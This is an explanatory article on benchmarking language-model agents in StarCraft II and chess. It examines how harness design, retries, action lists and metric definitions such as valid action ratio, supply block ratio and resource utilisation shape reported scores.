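# Measuring how competently language-model agents play multi-step games: valid actions, resource limits and sustained plans

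## How a language model plays a game, and what makes an action valid

A language-model agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act repeatedly in an environment, such as a website, a code base or a game. Researchers often test such agents with games. The agent issues a command, the game changes, and the agent chooses again, for anything from a few dozen to several thousand steps, until somebody wins or time runs out. Researchers call this a closed-loop test because the agent's earlier choices affect the situations it faces later. Each command must be legal, within the agent's resources and possible at the moment it reaches the game.

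Such tests reveal failures that an exam of separate questions would miss. An agent may know the price of a building and still order one it cannot pay for, or issue only legal commands for twenty minutes without making progress. But the scores can mislead, because luck can produce a good result, a lenient interface can hide a bad reply, and an agent can do well on some measures by hardly acting. How well a score reflects competence depends on how the interface turns the model's replies into game actions.

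### The decision loop

The game engine is the program that runs the game, keeping track of every piece and applying the rules. The model interacts with it only through the harness, which is the software around the model. The harness includes the model's prompts, tools and memory, as well as the code that parses its replies and handles its errors.

The loop begins when the harness turns the engine's data into text. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built on the strategy game StarCraft II, in which this text gives the clock, the player's resources, a numbered list of the player's units and buildings, the orders each can take, the visible enemies and the most recent commands. Four minutes into a game, the text already fills more than a page, so the harness merges all the workers on routine mining into one entry. It also lists units next to their nearest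 neighbours, because language models are poor at working out positions from text alone.

The model then replies, usually with some reasoning and then one or more commands. Shen and colleagues require the commands in JSON, a structured text format. Each command names an action, the units that carry it out and, where needed, a target. The StarCraft II agent in *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) chooses from a numbered menu and writes its choice in angle brackets. In the StarCraft II part of *Orak* (2025), a video game benchmark, the model writes five commands at a time and the game executes them in order.

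Next the harness parses the reply by searching the text for commands. Some parsers are strict, but the one in TextStarCraft II, an environment from *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023), combines pattern matching with a search for similar wording, so a slightly misworded order may still go through.

The game engine applies its own rules to the commands it receives, but some checks may happen before then. In SC2Arena's companion agent, an ordinary Python function tests each list of commands for syntax, resources, feasibility and the existence of the target. If a check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to a limit of three checks.

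What happens to a command that fails is up to the designer, and designers have chosen very differently. The harness in *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* throws illegal commands away. *LLM-PySC2* (2024), another StarCraft II environment, queries the model repeatedly and falls back on a default action if no valid response arrives. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, describe a platform on which models play one another, with a different policy for each game:

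- In chess, the model learns only that its move was invalid and gets three retries, a retry being another chance within the same turn. A fourth failure loses the game.
- In poker, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check, or a fold if there is a bet to answer.
- In Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion, the harness forfeits the turn of a model whose replies it repeatedly fails to parse.

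The same bad reply can thus lose the agent a whole game, lose it one turn or have no effect. After the engine processes the command, the loop starts again from the new state. A trace is the complete log of observations, messages and actions in one run, and without it a researcher knows little more than who won.

StarCraft II adds time pressure because the game keeps running while the player decides. At fast speed, its engine updates 22.4 times a second, according to *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017). *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to pause the game while the model generates its reply. One version of the paper's own agent needed 11.6 seconds per decision, during which a running game would have updated about 260 times. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the game keep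 running. This is possible because JEV, the model that picks the actions, only chooses from a list and typically answers in under half a second.

The harness also controls when it queries the model. In SC2Arena's companion agent, the harness does this mainly when the player has more than 170 minerals, enough for most basic purchases, with a fallback at longer intervals. This timing gives the model fewer chances to order things it cannot afford.

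### States, valid actions and what the player can see

The state of the game at one moment, s, consists of every unit, building, stockpile and timer on both sides. The set of valid actions, A(s), contains every command the engine can execute in that state. Any other command is invalid. Executing a valid command leads to a new state, which has its own set of valid actions.

The player rarely sees all of s, a limitation called partial observability. In StarCraft II, the "fog of war" hides the parts of the map where a player has no units, and in poker a player cannot see the opponent's cards. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal version, in which the environment has a hidden state and an observation function determines what the agent receives. Because any single observation is incomplete, the agent has to choose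 its actions based on its whole history of observations and actions. A language-model agent loses further information because the text in its prompt only summarizes the engine's data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their summary omits some of the finer attributes of individual units.

The fog affects whether a command is good much more than whether it is valid. Whether a player can build something depends mostly on that player's own money, supply and buildings, all of which the harness can print. Hidden information makes a command invalid mainly when its target has moved out of sight or died.

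Harnesses differ in how much of A(s) they reveal. In Game Arena's chess, the model gets the position and the moves so far, and must work out which moves are legal. SC2Arena lists the orders each type of unit can take and the resources each order requires, including orders the player currently lacks the resources for. JEV-Star reveals the most, because its harness filters the commands by prerequisites, supply, resources and available producers, and offers the model only those that pass. Few invalid actions can get through such a filter, even if the model understands the rules poorly.

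### One opening, six ways to fail

StarCraft II has three playable races. This example uses the Protoss, a technologically advanced alien people. Their workers, called Probes, carry minerals back to a headquarters building called the Nexus. Nebu explains in *Game Guide*, the developer's introduction for players, that all races build with minerals, while upgrades and higher-tier units also need vespene gas. The Protoss must build an Assimilator on a geyser before they can extract gas.

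Supply limits a player as well as money. Every unit takes up supply, and the supply cap sets how many units a player may have at once. The Nexus provides a little supply and each Pylon adds more, up to a maximum of 200 for a Protoss player, according to the supply chapter of the same *Game Guide* by Nebu. Buildings also unlock other buildings and units. A Gateway must stand on ground powered by a Pylon. The Gateway trains soldiers and allows the player to build a Cybernetics Core, which unlocks a better soldier called the Stalker. In SC2Arena's price list, a Probe costs 50 minerals, a Pylon 100, a Gateway 150, a Nexus 400, and a Stalker 125 plus 50 gas.

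Ma and colleagues print a position from 46 seconds into a TextStarCraft II game. The player has 105 minerals, one Nexus, one Pylon and two Assimilators, and uses 16 of 23 supply. From there a command can fail in six ways:

1. The reply contains no command that the parser can find. The model writes three paragraphs about expanding the economy and stops, or it leaves a bracket open.
2. The command lies outside the action space, the full list of commands open to this player in any state. "Build Barracks" is an example, because Barracks belong to the Terrans, the human race in the game.
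3. The command breaks a rule. "Train Stalker" is on the Protoss list, but the player has neither a Gateway nor a Cybernetics Core.
4. Resources are too low. "Build Gateway" costs 150 minerals, and the player has 105.
5. The player has reached the supply cap. After seven more Probes, supply stands at 23 of 23, and the engine refuses the next one however many minerals are in the bank. Another Pylon has to come first.
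6. The target no longer exists. A scouting Probe finds an enemy worker, the agent orders an attack on it, and the worker dies before the order arrives.

A command that fails several checks is counted only under the first. The Stalker command, for instance, would also have been too expensive. SC2Arena and JEV-Star together check for everything on the list, though they group the items differently. A missing or unknown command would fail in any state, and it is weak evidence of how well the agent plays, since a more lenient parser might have recovered it. The checks on rules, money, supply and targets depend on the state s. An agent that fails one of these has usually failed to use information in its prompt.

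In the TextStarCraft II game, the model gave five commands, which were to build a Nexus, a Pylon and a Gateway, train a Probe, and send a scout. Its prompt included an instruction to avoid commands that were not yet feasible. The harness queues the commands and releases one per step, and the player must have enough minerals for each command when it is released. The Nexus was first on the list and costs nearly four times what the player had, so that command was invalid unless almost 300 more minerals had come in by the time it was released.

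Lists of commands can also go wrong because each command changes the state for the next. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the player has 175 minerals, and the model orders a Pylon and a Zealot, a basic soldier, which require 100 each. Either order is valid alone, but the player doesn't have enough minerals for both. The model's reasoning mentioned the shortfall of 25, but it issued both orders on the assumption that the Gateway would accept one that slightly exceeded the minerals available. The Python function caught the error. Another check in the same system, which uses a language model, had earlier rejected a Stalker plus a Zealot for the same position because they would require 275 minerals. The rejection was correct, but the total should have been 225, because the checking model had added the Stalker's gas to the minerals.

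A valid command can still achieve nothing. Zhang and colleagues show a Terran agent that proposes a supply depot, the Terran counterpart of a Pylon, while it still has 18 unused supply. A depot adds 8, according to the fan encyclopedia Fandom, so the agent was about to spend resources on capacity it did not yet need. After simulating the next five seconds, it trained a worker instead. A version of JEV-Star without a planning model researched better weapons and armour for aircraft but never ordered a combat aircraft.

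The same agent never built a second Nexus. Its harness listed only affordable commands, so the Nexus would appear once the player held 400 minerals, but the agent kept buying cheaper things and the highest balance in its log was 335. Counting invalid actions would not reveal this problem, because each purchase was valid. The purchases were also consistent with Nebu's advice to human players, "Always spend resources." An agent that only waited would also have no invalid actions, since waiting is valid.

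### Why the set of valid actions keeps changing

A(s) changes often. Income adds commands to it, each purchase may remove some, and finished buildings unlock new technology. In one of JEV-Star's wins, the agent ordered a Gateway at 1:11, a Cybernetics Core at 2:01, a second Nexus at 2:57 and a Robotics Facility at 4:01. At 5:38 it ordered its first Immortal, a heavy ground unit that the Robotics Facility produces. No order for an Immortal could have succeeded in the first four minutes, and the one at 5:38 succeeded because of decisions the agent had made minutes earlier.

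The set of valid actions can also shrink. If the opponent destroys enough Pylons, the player cannot produce combat units, even with several bases and plenty of money. An agent therefore has to work out at every step which actions are possible, based on its own earlier choices and what the opponent has done.

### Why researchers use games

The rules of a game are explicit, so a program can check every command and every result without a human judge. Vinyals and colleagues add that games run anywhere with the same interface, so different groups can set the same challenge. They also say that game designers made the games difficult for people, so researchers cannot quietly tune the task to suit their own method.

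A researcher can also replay the same game situation with another agent by reusing the seed, the number that fixes the game's random events. This works fairly well in StarCraft II, because the engine is mostly deterministic and its main random elements are small variations in weapon speed and in the order of updates. Even with the same seed, the model's replies can vary from run to run, and an opponent that reacts to them will then play differently.

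The consequences of a choice in a game often come late. A task's horizon is the number of dependent decisions between its start and its outcome. The JEV-Star game with the Immortal at 5:38 ended in victory at 12:48, after the action model had made 701 decisions, including decisions to wait. Many of those decisions did not depend on one another, so the horizon was shorter than 701, but it was still far longer than in any question-and-answer test.

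### From text adventures to language-model agents

Text adventures were an early form of the same arrangement. The player types a short command such as "open door", a parser checks whether it matches an action the game supports, and the game prints the result. TextWorld (2018) and ALFWorld (2020) adapted this format for research, and ALFWorld also linked the text to a simulated physical environment.

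In 2017 the AI company DeepMind and Blizzard, the developer of StarCraft II, released the StarCraft II Learning Environment for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The agents received grids of numbers instead of text and chose among roughly 100 million possible actions. At every step the environment listed the types of action available, and Vinyals and colleagues treated choosing an unavailable one as an error, so they were already using the idea of A(s). Their first agents reached novice level on small exercises but made no real progress on the full game. Two years later, after training on a very large scale, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level.

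Language models began playing StarCraft II in late 2023 with TextStarCraft II. They made only the broad decisions, such as what to build, train or research, while scripts placed buildings and controlled fights. In 2025, SC2Arena let models play all three races and give orders to individual units. By September 2026, JEV-Star, in which GPT-6 sets the plan and JEV picks the actions, had beaten the strongest built-in opponent that plays without unfair advantages.

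These tests are meant to measure three things. The simplest is whether the agent issues commands that the engine can execute, usually reported as the valid action ratio, the share of all the agent's commands that were valid. The second is how well the agent handles limits, including whether it spends its income sensibly and raises its supply cap before reaching it. The third is whether it sustains a plan over many steps, such as passing up cheap purchases for a minute to pay for a Nexus. A program can easily count invalid commands in a trace, but someone has to establish what the agent's plan was before checking whether the agent kept to it.

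## What the measures count, with a worked example

Two hypothetical agents each play a 600-second game of StarCraft II as the Protoss. Agent A issues 200 commands. The harness cannot parse 20 of them, A lacks the resources for 30, and the supply cap blocks another 10. The game engine executes the remaining 140. A also spends 45 seconds at its supply cap. Agent B issues 40 commands, and the engine executes every one. Two of them train Probes, and the other 38 walk a Probe around the base.

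Anyone watching would say that A is the better player. B has built almost nothing and will lose to the first serious attack. But B scores better than A on several common measures, and A's scores depend heavily on how the researcher counts.

### Valid and invalid actions

The basic formulas are simple:

- Valid action ratio = valid actions ÷ all actions issued
- Invalid action rate = 1 − valid action ratio

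A's valid action ratio is 140 ÷ 200, or 70%, and its invalid action rate is 30%. B scores 100% and 0%.

Papers differ in which failures they count. Zhang and colleagues count every command that the game engine cannot execute, which includes all 60 of A's failures. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much narrower definition for its 34 browser games, which the model plays from screenshots. An action is invalid if the model fails to produce a usable tool call (a structured request to run a function) or if the call falls outside the game's controls, such as a mouse click in a keyboard-only game. Pressing a permitted key is always valid, even if the character walks into a wall. By this definition, only A's 20 malformed commands would count, and its invalid action rate would drop from 30% to 10%.

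Ouyang and colleagues treat their invalid action rate as a proxy for following instructions, and it measures little else. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all had invalid action rates of 0.0% when they played using named game actions such as "jump", but each completed only about 21% of the tasks. A human novice with the same limit of 100 actions per task completed 55%.

*DSGBench* (2025), a set of strategy games for testing agents, includes "grounding accuracy", which is the number of successful grounding actions divided by the number attempted. Grounding means turning a decision in words into an action in the game, so grounding accuracy is close to a valid action ratio.

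### Time at the supply cap

Shen and colleagues measure how long the player is stuck at the supply cap. Ma and colleagues do much the same but call supply "population", and they add a measure of how much of the cap the player uses. Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, took over the population measures to test EpicStar, an agent that reuses actions from past victories. The formulas are:

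- Supply block ratio = time at the supply cap ÷ total game time
- Population block ratio = time at the supply cap ÷ game time, with both counted only until the player first reaches 200 supply
- Average population utilisation = the average of (supply used ÷ supply cap) over all steps until the player first reaches 200 supply

A's supply block ratio is 45 ÷ 600, or 7.5%. Lower is better.

The cutoff at 200 matters for strong players, because a player who reaches the maximum of 200 supply has done nothing wrong by staying there. Suppose a player is stuck at lower supply caps for 45 seconds, reaches 200 after 480 seconds and stays there until winning at 600 seconds. The population block ratio is 45 ÷ 480, or 9.4%. The supply block ratio, taken literally, also counts the last 120 seconds, so it is 165 ÷ 600, or 27.5%, which makes the same game look about three times worse.

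How a game ends can distort these figures too. EpicStar did not accept surrender from opponents it had beaten, so its games continued until it filled its supply. Wu and Hu give this as a reason their block ratios do not correspond to their win rates.

Time at the cap is also only a rough guide to lost production. A Zealot takes two supply, so a player at 22 of 23 cannot train one, but the block ratio does not count that time. It does count time at the cap when the player has no money, even though being at the cap then loses the player nothing.

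Average population utilisation detects the opposite mistake of buying far more supply than the army needs. Ma and colleagues found some evidence that it correlates with good play. They trained models on records of games that an agent had won, sorted by this measure. A model trained on the top quarter won 54 games out of 100, while one trained on the bottom quarter won 29.

This measure works poorly for an agent that does very little, though. A Protoss player starts with 12 Probes and a cap of 15, so an agent that issued no commands would score 80% until an opponent killed its Probes. The best average in Ma and colleagues' main comparison of models was lower, at 76%.

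An agent that trained three Probes and never built a Pylon would score even higher on utilisation, at 100%, with 15 of 15 supply used. The block ratio would reveal the problem, because the agent would spend nearly the whole game at the cap. It therefore makes sense to read the two measures together.

### Why agent B's perfect record is not competence

B scores well on both. Its two extra Probes bring it to 14 of 15 supply, so its utilisation is about 93% for as long as the opponent leaves it alone. Its block ratio is 0% and its valid action ratio is 100%. A scores worse than B on validity and time at the cap, and probably on utilisation too, because a growing player has to add Pylons before it needs them.

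All these measures assess only what an agent attempts, without accounting for how ambitious it is. A tried to expand, so it had to judge when it had enough resources to build a Gateway and when it would need another Pylon, and it sometimes judged wrong. B never faced those decisions. Its record shows that it can format a command to move a Probe, but not whether it could run an economy.

Counting executed commands helps a little. The engine executed 14 of A's commands per minute and 4 of B's. *DSGBench* includes both actions per minute and effective actions per minute, and the second is more informative if "effective" means more than "executed". If walking in circles does not count as effective, B's rate falls from 4 per minute to 0.2, because only its two Probes in ten minutes count.

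Real agents can also choose valid actions much more often without playing much better. Zhang and colleagues had a small model review its commands before sending them. Its valid action ratio rose from 25% to 78%, but its win rate against a strong built-in opponent rose only from 0% to 5%.

### Is high resource utilisation good or bad?

B used only 100 minerals in ten minutes, which should make its weakness obvious. Several papers report a "resource utilisation ratio" that should reflect this, but a high value counts as good in some of them and not in others.

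Shen and colleagues define the ratio as total resources spent divided by the number of game timesteps. They consider a higher value better because it means the agent turns more income into units and upgrades.

Ma and colleagues write the formula as "Total Minerals + Total Gas Used" divided by game duration, counted until the player first reaches 200 supply. They say a higher value means the player is underusing its resources. Wu and Hu repeat the formula, describe it as resources spent relative to the game's duration, and say a high value may indicate poor use.

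As described, both versions are spending rates. They use different units of time and stop counting at different points, but neither difference would turn a good score into a bad one. A player who spends more per minute may be spending on the wrong things, but that is different from leaving resources unused. So the formula as described supports Shen and colleagues' interpretation.

Some of the published values seem too high to be spending rates. Shen and colleagues report averages of about 8 to 12 resources per timestep. Elsewhere in the paper they equate 20 steps with 30 seconds, and if the same step applies here, their agents spent roughly 300 to 460 resources per minute, which is plausible for a weak economy. Ma and colleagues report values from 3,131 to 30,356. A Terran player in one of Zhang and colleagues' examples was collecting about 1,600 minerals and gas per minute at three and a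 half minutes. Spending 30,356 per minute would be about 19 times that rate, and spending 30,356 per second would be impossible.

So the larger numbers are probably not spending rates. They may be totals that nobody divided by the duration, since thousands or tens of thousands is a reasonable amount to spend over a whole game. Or "Total Minerals" may refer to minerals in the bank, which the wording allows because "Used" appears only after "Gas". If the number did include idle minerals, it would make sense to say that higher is worse. The paper does not settle which explanation is right, so answering that would require checking the code that produced the figures.

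With GPT-4 Turbo, EpicStar scored 11,483 on this measure and won 15 of 20 games, while the older agent that Wu and Hu compared it with scored 8,306 and won 12. On Wu and Hu's own interpretation of the measure, the agent that won more games was worse at managing resources, but on Shen and colleagues' interpretation it was better. Until it is clear how the measure is calculated, it would be unwise to draw either conclusion or to compare these values with those from SC2Arena.

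Zhang and colleagues use a measure with a much clearer meaning:

- Resource conversion rate = total resources spent ÷ total resources collected

Suppose A collects 12,000 resources and spends 9,000, while B collects 7,000 and spends 100. B does much worse on both measures. Its conversion rate is 1.4%, compared with 75% for A, and its spending rate is about 0.17 resources per second, compared with 15 for A.

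The spending rate and the conversion rate can disagree about other agents. An agent that loses most of its workers early, collects 500 minerals and spends them all has a perfect conversion rate but hardly any economy. Only the spending rate shows how small that economy is, because the conversion rate measures how much of what the agent collected went unspent. *DSGBench* also measures separately how fast an agent gathers resources and how efficiently it uses them.

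Human players have dealt with this problem for years. Liquipedia's *Spending quotient* describes a measure that combines a player's rate of collection with the average amount left unspent, and higher is better. The measure accounts for income, so a player with 500 unspent minerals scores higher if their income is high than if it is low. Decent evidence links the quotient to skill, at least among people. Chen, Aitchison and Sweetser's *Improving StarCraft II Player League Prediction with Macro-Level Features* used it in a program that predicts a player's league from a recorded game. The program named the exact league 61.7% of the time, against 47.3% for the best earlier method. Earlier attempts had relied heavily on features such as actions per minute.

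That result may not carry over to language models. Human players in the same league all try to win in broadly similar ways, whereas an agent may spend everything on one kind of upgrade that it never uses. None of the spending measures shows whether a purchase was sensible.

### Commands, turns and games

A valid action ratio also depends on what goes in the denominator. When a model sends several commands in one reply, the researcher has to decide whether to score each command separately or the reply as a whole.

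Suppose A sent its 200 commands in 50 replies of four commands each. If the 60 invalid commands filled 15 replies, the other 35 contained only valid commands, and A scores 70% per reply. If every reply contained at least one invalid command, A scores 0% per reply. A scores 70% per command in both cases.

Shen and colleagues divide valid decisions by all decisions attempted. Zhang and colleagues run their agent on SC2Arena but divide valid actions by all actions issued. Shen and colleagues' formula doesn't specify how to score a decision that contains three valid commands and one invalid one. Ouyang and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only one action per reply.

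Batches also make the score for the same reply depend on how the harness handles the list of commands. Say the player has 250 minerals and the model orders a Gateway for 150, a Pylon for 100 and a Probe for 50. The Gateway and the Pylon use up all the minerals. If the harness sends the commands straight through, two of the three succeed and the score is 67%. If it rejects any list that contains an error, the score is 0%. If it holds the Probe for a few seconds until more minerals come in, the score is 100%.

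The way games are combined also affects the score. Suppose A and B were the same agent on two different days. Adding up the commands gives 180 valid ones out of 240, or 75%. Averaging the two games' percentages gives 85%, because the short game with 40 commands counts as much as the long one with 200. Ouyang and colleagues add up the actions across all runs, so long runs carry more weight. This is the right way to estimate how often an action fails, but it can hide a few short games in which the agent failed constantly.

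The strictest measure is the share of games with no invalid actions. A scores 0% on its game and B scores 100%. This seems too strict for StarCraft II, where one order issued without enough resources rarely matters. It makes more sense in a game where an illegal move means defeat.

### Waiting, repairs and retries

Most harnesses let the agent choose to do nothing. Shen and colleagues list "Do nothing and just wait" among their example plans, and the action menu that Wu and Hu give their agent includes an empty action. Researchers call such a command a no-op. An agent needs it because waiting is sometimes the right decision, but counting no-ops as valid actions raises the valid action ratio without reducing the number of mistakes. If A had issued 200 no-ops on top of its 200 commands, its ratio would have been 340 ÷ 400, or 85%, with the same 60 mistakes. Researchers can easily avoid this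 by reporting no-ops separately.

A harness can also replace invalid commands with no-ops. If it did this to all 60 of A's invalid commands, and the researcher scored only what reached the engine, A would score 100%. The GameWorld harness turns unknown commands into no-ops, but Ouyang and colleagues record the original command as invalid, so the replacement does not improve the score.

Their harness also silently repairs some commands. It changes the key name "left" to "ArrowLeft", and it can replace a key the game does not accept with an equivalent one that is permitted. Ma and colleagues' search for similar wording has a similar effect. Such repairs are reasonable if the aim is to test how well a model plays rather than how well it remembers key names. But a repaired command reflects the harness as well as the model, and a log that contains only the repaired version doesn't show what each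 contributed.

Here is how A's 70% would change under different policies, if nothing else about its game changed:

- The parser repairs 15 of the 20 malformed commands and the engine can execute them. The ratio is 155 ÷ 200, or 77.5%.
- The harness leaves commands it cannot parse out of the log. The ratio is 140 ÷ 180, or 77.8%.
- The harness hides every option that A cannot afford or has no supply for, and A skips those turns. The ratio is 140 ÷ 160, or 87.5%.
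- The harness returns each invalid command with an error message, A corrects all 60 at the first retry, and the researcher counts only the final versions. The ratio is 200 ÷ 200, or 100%.

If the researcher in the last case counted every attempt, the ratio would be 200 ÷ 260, or 77%. The difference can be large. Shen and colleagues found that adding checks and corrections raised the same small model's valid action ratio from 19% to 48%.

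The final ratio is worth reporting because a corrected command is still useful to the player. It measures the model and harness together, which is what somebody using the agent will get. The ratio on first attempts better reflects the model's own ability. If a paper reports both ratios and the number of retries, readers can see how much the harness contributes.

### How errors add up over a long game

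A small chance of failure at each step can add up to a large chance of failure over a whole game. If each step is valid with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability that all n steps are valid is pⁿ.

If each of an agent's actions has a 99% chance of being valid, the chance of 100 valid actions in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At that rate, the agent would get through the 701 decisions in the JEV-Star victory described earlier without an invalid action less than once in 1,000 tries. To have an even chance of 1,000 valid actions in a row, it would need to act validly about 99.93% of the time.

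These numbers matter most when an invalid action ends the game. If an invalid action only delays the agent by a few seconds, the expected number of errors is a better guide. An agent with 99% validity makes about ten invalid actions in 1,000, which may do little harm in StarCraft II.

Retries greatly increase an agent's chance of getting through a game. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of attempts and loses the game if it runs out of attempts on any turn. With k attempts per turn, it gets through a turn with probability 1 − 0.1ᵏ, and through a 40-turn game with probability (1 − 0.1ᵏ)⁴⁰.

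| Attempts allowed per turn | Share of 40-turn games that finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 66.9% |
| 3 | 96.1% |
| 4 | 99.6% |

Game Arena's chess rules allow four attempts per turn. On this arithmetic, an agent that almost never finishes a game under strict rules would finish 99.6% of its games under Game Arena's, despite knowing the rules of chess no better. It would still make between four and five illegal attempts in a typical game, which nobody could tell from the completion rate alone.

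Treating failures as independent is a simplification, and the error can go in either direction. An agent is more likely to order something unaffordable when it is poor, and more likely to make an illegal chess move late in the game, so the failure rate changes from step to step. It also depends on the agent's own history. Ouyang and colleagues observed that weaker models tended to forget which actions were available as the context grew longer, and that some kept repeating the same ineffective action. A's 30 unaffordable commands might be 30 separate misjudgements, or one premature order for a Nexus that it repeated until it had enough money.

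Repeated mistakes make retries much less useful. Suppose that on 1% of turns the model misreads the position so badly that every attempt fails, and that on all other turns it fails on about 9.1% of attempts. The failure rate on first attempts is still 10%. But with four attempts per turn, only about 67% of 40-turn games finish, instead of the 99.6% that would finish if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of failing.

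When no retries are allowed, clustering of errors can help the agent instead. Suppose it makes no errors in half of its games and fails on 20% of turns in the other half, perhaps because some openings are less familiar. The average failure rate is again 10%, but about 50% of games finish, nearly all of them from the error-free half. If errors were independent, only 1.5% would finish.

Calculating completion rates from an average validity score is therefore risky. It is better to count the games that finished and to report how often a retry succeeded after one, two and three failures. If the success rate falls with each retry, the attempts are not independent.

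### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | How an agent or harness can inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid action ratio (or a low invalid action rate) | Malformed commands and, under the broader definition, commands that the current state rules out | Whether the commands were useful, and what the agent never tried | Few and safe commands, no-ops, silent repairs, menus of legal options, counting only the final attempt |
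| Supply block ratio (lower is better) | Failure to add supply in time | Excess supply, and whether the player had money for more units | Hardly building any units, or buying far too much supply |
| Population block ratio (lower is better) | The same failure, without penalising a player who has reached 200 supply | The same things, and everything after the player first reaches 200 | The same methods |
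| Average population utilisation | Supply that the player bought and did not use | Lost production at the cap, and the size and quality of the army | Doing nothing from the start, or never raising the cap |
| Resource utilisation, as spending over time | A small economy or slow spending | The share of income left idle, and whether the purchases made sense | Buying expensive things with no use for them |
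| Resource conversion rate | Income that the player collected and did not spend | The size of the economy, and whether the purchases made sense | Collecting very little and spending all of it, or buying useless things |
| Share of games finished without losing to an invalid action | Whether invalid actions stop the agent from playing a whole game | Illegal attempts that a retry fixed, and the quality of legal moves | More retries, default moves, or shorter games |

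## Chess tests of legal moves

Chess lacks most of the complications of StarCraft II. Moves use no resources, both players see the whole board, and the opponent waits for each move. A short program can list every legal move in any position. A command usually fails either because the harness could not find a move in the reply or because the move broke the rules.

### How much help the harness gives

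*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a lot of help. On each turn, the model can ask for the current board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It has up to ten exchanges with the harness per turn and three attempts per exchange to name a usable action, and it loses the game if it exceeds either limit. The model plays Black and sees no earlier moves. Its first opponent chooses at random among the legal moves, and a program with no chess skill would finish every game by asking for the list and copying the first entry.

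*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) has language models play chess against one another. The prompt normally gives the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a one-line text code, along with the last ten moves. The researchers can also include a list of legal moves. A model that gives a bad reply gets five retries before it forfeits the game.

Game Arena's chess never provides a list of legal moves and allows three unexplained retries per turn. The harness does accept moves with small notation errors, such as a missing symbol for check. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested 11 models. Each pair played 40 games, with each model playing White in 20.

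Tests of small models trained only on chess games can be much stricter. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) allows no retries, and one illegal move forfeits the game. It defines legality as the share of games against the chess engine Stockfish that the model completes without an illegal move.

### Games that end in errors

Kolasani and colleagues had each model play 30 games against the random opponent. On average, errors ended 71.9% of games for ordinary models and 24.4% for reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer.

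Those averages depend heavily on which models they include. The paper says they cover the 44 models that scored above zero, but they match its full results only if they also include models that scored zero. There were 35 such models, and each lost every game through errors. For the 44 alone, the averages from the full results are about 41% for ordinary models and 9% for reasoning models.

Most of the errors were about format. Across a subset of 76 models, Kolasani and colleagues counted, per 1,000 moves, about 123 replies in which the harness found no usable action and about 75 illegal moves. Some models also got stuck in loops. Claude 3 Haiku used up its ten exchanges in 90% of its games, which typically means that a model keeps asking for the board and the list of legal moves without ever moving. The illegal moves are harder to excuse, because the model could always ask for the list, and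 sometimes it chose a move that was not on the list even after asking for it.

The test's main score gives one point for a win and half a point for a draw, divided by the number of games. This rewards a model that avoids errors even if it never wins:

- GPT-4 32K won none of its 33 games. It drew 32 by reaching the limit of 100 moves and scored 48.5%.
- DeepSeek-R1 checkmated its opponent in 7 of 31 games. It lost 18 games through errors and scored 32.3%.

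DeepSeek-R1 was clearly better at winning chess games, and GPT-4 32K was better at using the harness. Kolasani and colleagues also tried combining the two abilities by having DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini propose replies and another model from the GPT-4.1 family write the final one. The combination finished every game and scored 62.9%. GPT-4.1-mini won no games when it filled all the roles, so the improvement probably came from DeepSeek-R1's chess ability, which its errors had been hiding.

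Liu and colleagues report parsing errors and illegal moves separately for each model, which makes this kind of problem much easier to see. Here are two models that played without the list, with each figure a share of all attempts:

| Model | Could not parse | Illegal move | Legal move | Legal share of readable moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4% | 40.8% | 57.8% | 58.6% |

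DeepSeek-V3 has the higher valid action ratio, but O3 follows the rules of chess far better. O3 was also the top-rated language model in the tournament. Liu and colleagues treat its unreadable replies as failures to follow the required format, and note that such models often corrected themselves on a retry. Reasoning models' replies were limited to 16,384 tokens (word fragments), so some may have been cut off before they were complete.

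To measure how well the better models played, beyond avoiding errors, Kolasani and colleagues had them play Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength, and estimated their ratings on Elo, the usual chess scale. A player rated R has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S − R) ÷ 400)) against an opponent rated S, so a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 91%. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, reached about 758, compared with 611 for the average chess.com user and −122 for the random player. o3 made no fatal errors in its games against the random player, so its remaining weakness was in choosing good moves.

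Even these ratings depend partly on the harness. On its high setting, o4-mini timed out in 8 of 30 games against the engine's second level. Kolasani and colleagues say they count timeouts as losses in this phase, but their totals for the rated games match the number of games that did not time out. If they excluded the timeouts, the rating measures only how well o4-mini plays in games where it does not time out.

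### What a list of legal moves changes

Giving a model the list can make a large difference in rule knowledge disappear. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions from their tournament, asking for a single move in each. The figures show how often each model chose a legal one:

| Model | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| O3 | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% |
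| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 92.9% | 87.6% |

When the models are given a list of legal moves, they only have to copy an entry, which most of them can do, and the first four look about equally reliable. Without the list, O3 almost always finds a legal move and Qwen3-8B almost never does.

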